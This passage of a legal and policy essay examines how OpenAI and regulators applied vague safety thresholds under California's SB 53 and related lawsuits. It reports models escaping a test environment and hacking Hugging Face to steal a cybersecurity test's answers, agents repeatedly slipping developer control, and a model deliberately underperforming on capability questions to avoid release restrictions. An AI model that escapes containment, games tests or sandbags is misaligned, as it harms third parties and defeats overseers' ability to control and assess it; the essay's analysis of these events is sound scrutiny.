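Several people who knew the framework well rejected this reading. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who thought OpenAI was calling the criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it had not followed its plan. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, also found the language clear. She wrote for the Midas Project, a party to the dispute, but she is right that under SB 53 no independent body can settle such questions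 before a release.

Even on its own reading, OpenAI had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy, and it had no reliable test for that. It used its own experts' judgment and substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Nolan reports that OpenAI concluded the model "did not demonstrate" the ability.

OpenAI thus resolved two similar doubts in opposite ways in one document. It assumed that the model had High hacking ability because it could not rule this out, but it assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it could not reliably measure it. If OpenAI had treated autonomy the way it treated hacking, it would have needed the missing protections even under its own interpretation of the framework.

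The rest of the system card also gives reasons to doubt the second assumption. In the section on hacking, OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". CAISI, the government's testing center, saw the model reach new findings after tens of hours of analysis. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about its abilities, in some cases while reasoning about how to avoid restrictions on its release. These findings don't prove that the model could have worked against OpenAI for days without help, but they make a failure to "demonstrate" autonomy in substitute tests weak grounds for assuming that it lacked the ability.

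A court would have had little guidance in choosing between the two readings. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, because that party could have been clearer. If they treated safety frameworks the same way, a company would gain nothing from vague wording. But SB 53 contains no such rule, and only the company that wrote the framework has inside knowledge of what it was supposed to mean.

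No court has had to choose so far. The attorney general's office told Fortune in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In May, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the Frontier Governance Framework. The company uses it to assess every new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and assigns the model a tier from one to three for each.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of further violations in September. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not mention the tiers. OpenAI had instead used its Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it complied. It said the newer document shows how its existing practices fit legal requirements.

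This second accusation is much easier to check than the first, because anyone can look for a tier in a system card, while outsiders can't easily find out whether a model has long-range autonomy. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 also requires it to publish summaries of its risk assessments.

### Whether the Hugging Face attack was "Critical"

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. This was direct evidence of what the models could do, unlike a null result, and people still disagreed about which threshold the models had reached.

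The Preparedness Framework has one level above High. OpenAI defines it in two ways. The table compares the first definition with what was publicly known in July.

| Requirement for "Critical" | The July attack |
|---|---|
| "functional zero-day exploits", which use flaws unknown to the software's makers | The models exploited at least one |
| "of all severity levels" | Unclear, since nobody had shown that the flaws included the most serious kinds |
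| "in many hardened real-world critical systems" | The models broke out of OpenAI's test environment and into one outside company |
| "without human intervention" | No person directed the attack |

Under the second definition, a model is Critical if it can devise and carry out an entirely new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The models in July had even less direction, because nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. It is harder to say whether their methods were new. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that they combined stolen credentials with an unknown flaw, as human hackers have often done.

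Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, collected the critics' arguments. Calvin thought the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the definition. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading favored the Critical rating, because the models had worked alone over a weekend, tried different approaches and chained several unknown flaws. But Johnston conceded that the phrase "all severity levels" left room for dispute, since it might require, for example, a flaw that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

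Read literally, the first definition might exclude a model that could break into every bank in the country using only the most serious flaws, because it hadn't also found minor ones. OpenAI surely didn't intend that, so a less literal reading makes more sense. The words "many" and "critical" are a better reason to doubt that a model meets the definition. One successful break-in shows that a model can defeat one company's defenses, but it is only weak evidence that the model can defeat those of many hospitals or power companies.

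More testing could have answered some of these questions, but not what "all severity levels" meant. OpenAI had to decide that, and a higher classification would bring heavier obligations. It has to put safeguards in place before releasing a High model. For a Critical model, it has promised to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the rating but promised a technical report. In a post on August 7, it confirmed that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. That rating is defensible, given Sol's failures against AISI's hardest simulated network, but those results do not help rate the stronger, unreleased model. In the same post, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and in September it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical.

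The company thus returned to precautionary classification within three weeks of disclosing the attack. It may have learned from the incident, or Astra's test results may have left it little choice. Either way, it accepted a burdensome rating before it had proof that the rating was warranted, which counts against the suspicion that developers are cautious only when it is easy.

The attack also weakened OpenAI's February defense that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. Johnston asked where the protections against misalignment were, now that the company's models had plainly worked alone for days. The February judgment may still have been right, because different models carried out the attack, but the attack shows that the missing protections were meant for a real danger, which materialized less than six months later.

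### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on November 16. The first page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, but not SB 53. The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other law covers public nuisances, meaning interference with rights that a whole community shares.

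Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from, missed signs in the preceding weeks that they had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. The attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and misled the public about how securely it tested its models.

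The last two allegations resemble SB 53's duties to follow a framework and avoid misleading statements. A business practice that breaks another law can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law, so Bonta might still try to rely on SB 53 indirectly. But a prosecutor has good reasons not to build a case around it.

The attack caused nothing close to the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage that SB 53 addresses. Hugging Face reported that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. To connect the attack to SB 53, the state would have to prove that it revealed a material risk of harm thousands of times worse, and the trial could become a dispute between experts about what the models might do next.

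The law's rules on reporting incidents don't fit this case well either. A developer must report four kinds of incident (Regulatory Oversight, 2025). Three involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has happened. The fourth is a model deceptively getting around its developer's controls "outside of testing" in a way that shows a significantly higher catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the attack began in a test. The state could argue that an attack on another company is no longer testing, but it doesn't have to prove this under the general laws.

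Those laws were also meant to cover situations that legislators had not foreseen. *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* emphasizes that the legislature gave the Unfair Competition Law "broad, sweeping language" so that it would cover new kinds of misconduct. To show that OpenAI misled people about its test environment, the state needs evidence of what the company said and knew, but it doesn't need to measure any model's capabilities.

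The remedies differ too. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The state is asking for only $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law, from each of two defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its business. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, but $5 billion if it instead counted a million misled users. Bonta is also asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up any profits from them and return money it obtained improperly, which might cost it far more than an SB 53 penalty.

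OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. According to Boone, Pusateri pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for recognizing when agents depart from its instructions. He also said OpenAI had cooperated with the attorney general's office, but Bonta accuses the company of refusing to provide details of the other incidents.

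The reply is relevant to how hard such agents are to control, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled people. It is also a weak defense against the charge of carelessness, because the court in *The T.J. Hooper* held a tug company liable for lacking radios even though few tug owners supplied them at the time.

Bonta criticizes OpenAI for removing safeguards from models while experimenting with them. Developers have to do this, because refusals would hide what a model can do. Bonta's main complaint, that OpenAI did it without adequate containment or supervision, is reasonable. But if companies conclude that thorough testing exposes them to lawsuits, some may test less, and their null results will be weaker evidence that a model lacks hazardous capabilities.

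The state avoided a capability threshold but still faces the problem of vague language. A judge who finds that OpenAI acted unfairly will have to tell it what to do. An order to use "adequate" safeguards would raise the same problem of vagueness that defeated the FTC in *LabMD*. An order to disconnect certain test machines from the internet, or to have staff review alerts within an hour, would be much easier to enforce. OpenAI has already promised more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access, so the state could ask the court to turn those promises into specific requirements.

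Florida has also relied on general law. In June its attorney general sued OpenAI for releasing ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). The office bases its authority to sue on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and on common law. Such cases can punish a company for what it has done or said, but they give other developers little notice of which models need which precautions.

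### A federal framework that nobody outside can read

The federal government has gone further than California in avoiding a public definition. In June, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it is not intended to require licenses. But the administration had still not published the framework in October, so the public could not tell which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*). In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, 2026, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

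There are reasonable arguments for keeping some of the framework secret. A good test of hacking or weapons design may contain methods that would help an attacker, or reveal what the government knows about its adversaries. If officials use a classified benchmark to decide which models the framework covers, developers also can't train a model to score just below the threshold, as they could with a published test. Defenders of the framework can also say that, because it is voluntary, no company risks punishment for misreading it.

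Events in June weaken the last argument. The government used export controls to take Claude Fable 5 off the market, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner calls the framework a de facto licensing system because of these actions. A developer that saw this happen to its competitors may not feel free to decline.

Officials could also keep the test questions classified while publishing the kinds of harm they are concerned about, how much help counts, how long they have to decide and how a company can appeal. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does something similar for attacks on nuclear plants, keeping only some of the details secret.

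Without that information, a company's null result is of limited use. The company can show that its model failed every public test of hacking and still not know whether the model passed the government's tests. If officials tell the company that its model is covered, neither the company nor outside researchers can check whether the officials elicited the capability properly, or whether a score reflects a real danger or a badly designed task.

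Conner also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. That matters because Britain's AISI has produced some of the best public evidence about what these models can do. It received GPT-5.3-Codex before release and found the jailbreak described above. If American companies could no longer give AISI early access, people outside the US government would know less about new models at release, when the information is most useful.

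For American developers, the uncertainty probably encourages submitting more models than necessary. Submitting a model that turns out not to be covered may delay its release by a few weeks, while a developer that releases one officials consider dangerous could have to take it off the market, as happened to Anthropic. In the compliance model described earlier, a penalty this large relative to the burden of precaution leads to excessive care. A foreign company that publishes its weights has much less to lose, so the framework may place the greatest burden on the developers that already cooperate.

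### When doubt led to caution

| Dispute | What was unclear | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability | Whether the model met a vague definition | OpenAI | It assumed the higher level |
| GPT-5.3-Codex's misalignment protections | Whether they required long-range autonomy | OpenAI | It chose the narrower duty |
| The July models | The meaning of "Critical" | OpenAI | It rated Sol High, and later treated Astra as possibly Critical |
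| *California v. OpenAI* | How the attack related to catastrophic risk | The attorney general | He sued under general laws |
| Federal testing | Which models the framework covers | Federal officials | They kept the answer private |

OpenAI made the first three decisions, so differences between companies can't explain why only some were cautious. The practical burden of caution explains the difference better. When OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, it had already spent months building the necessary filters and could sell the model on the same day. Adequate misalignment protections did not yet exist, and waiting for them could have delayed the release. Astra is the main exception, but by August OpenAI was also under public pressure, and state investigators were about to take an interest.

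Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first safety framework, has described the same incentive. According to Gallagher, he said the framework created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety requirements. That reduces the pressure to conclude that a model is below a threshold, but only because crossing the threshold now has weaker consequences.

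Google faced a lower-stakes version of this choice that month. Its framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". An updated mode of Gemini 3 scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark, against 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google at first told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied, then added that it had done more tests and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. Neither answer established how large an increase must be to count as "material", though more than doubling the score seems to qualify.

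Exact numbers help, but a company can still decide for itself which models they apply to. In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that had scored 71.9 percent. According to Gallagher, xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.
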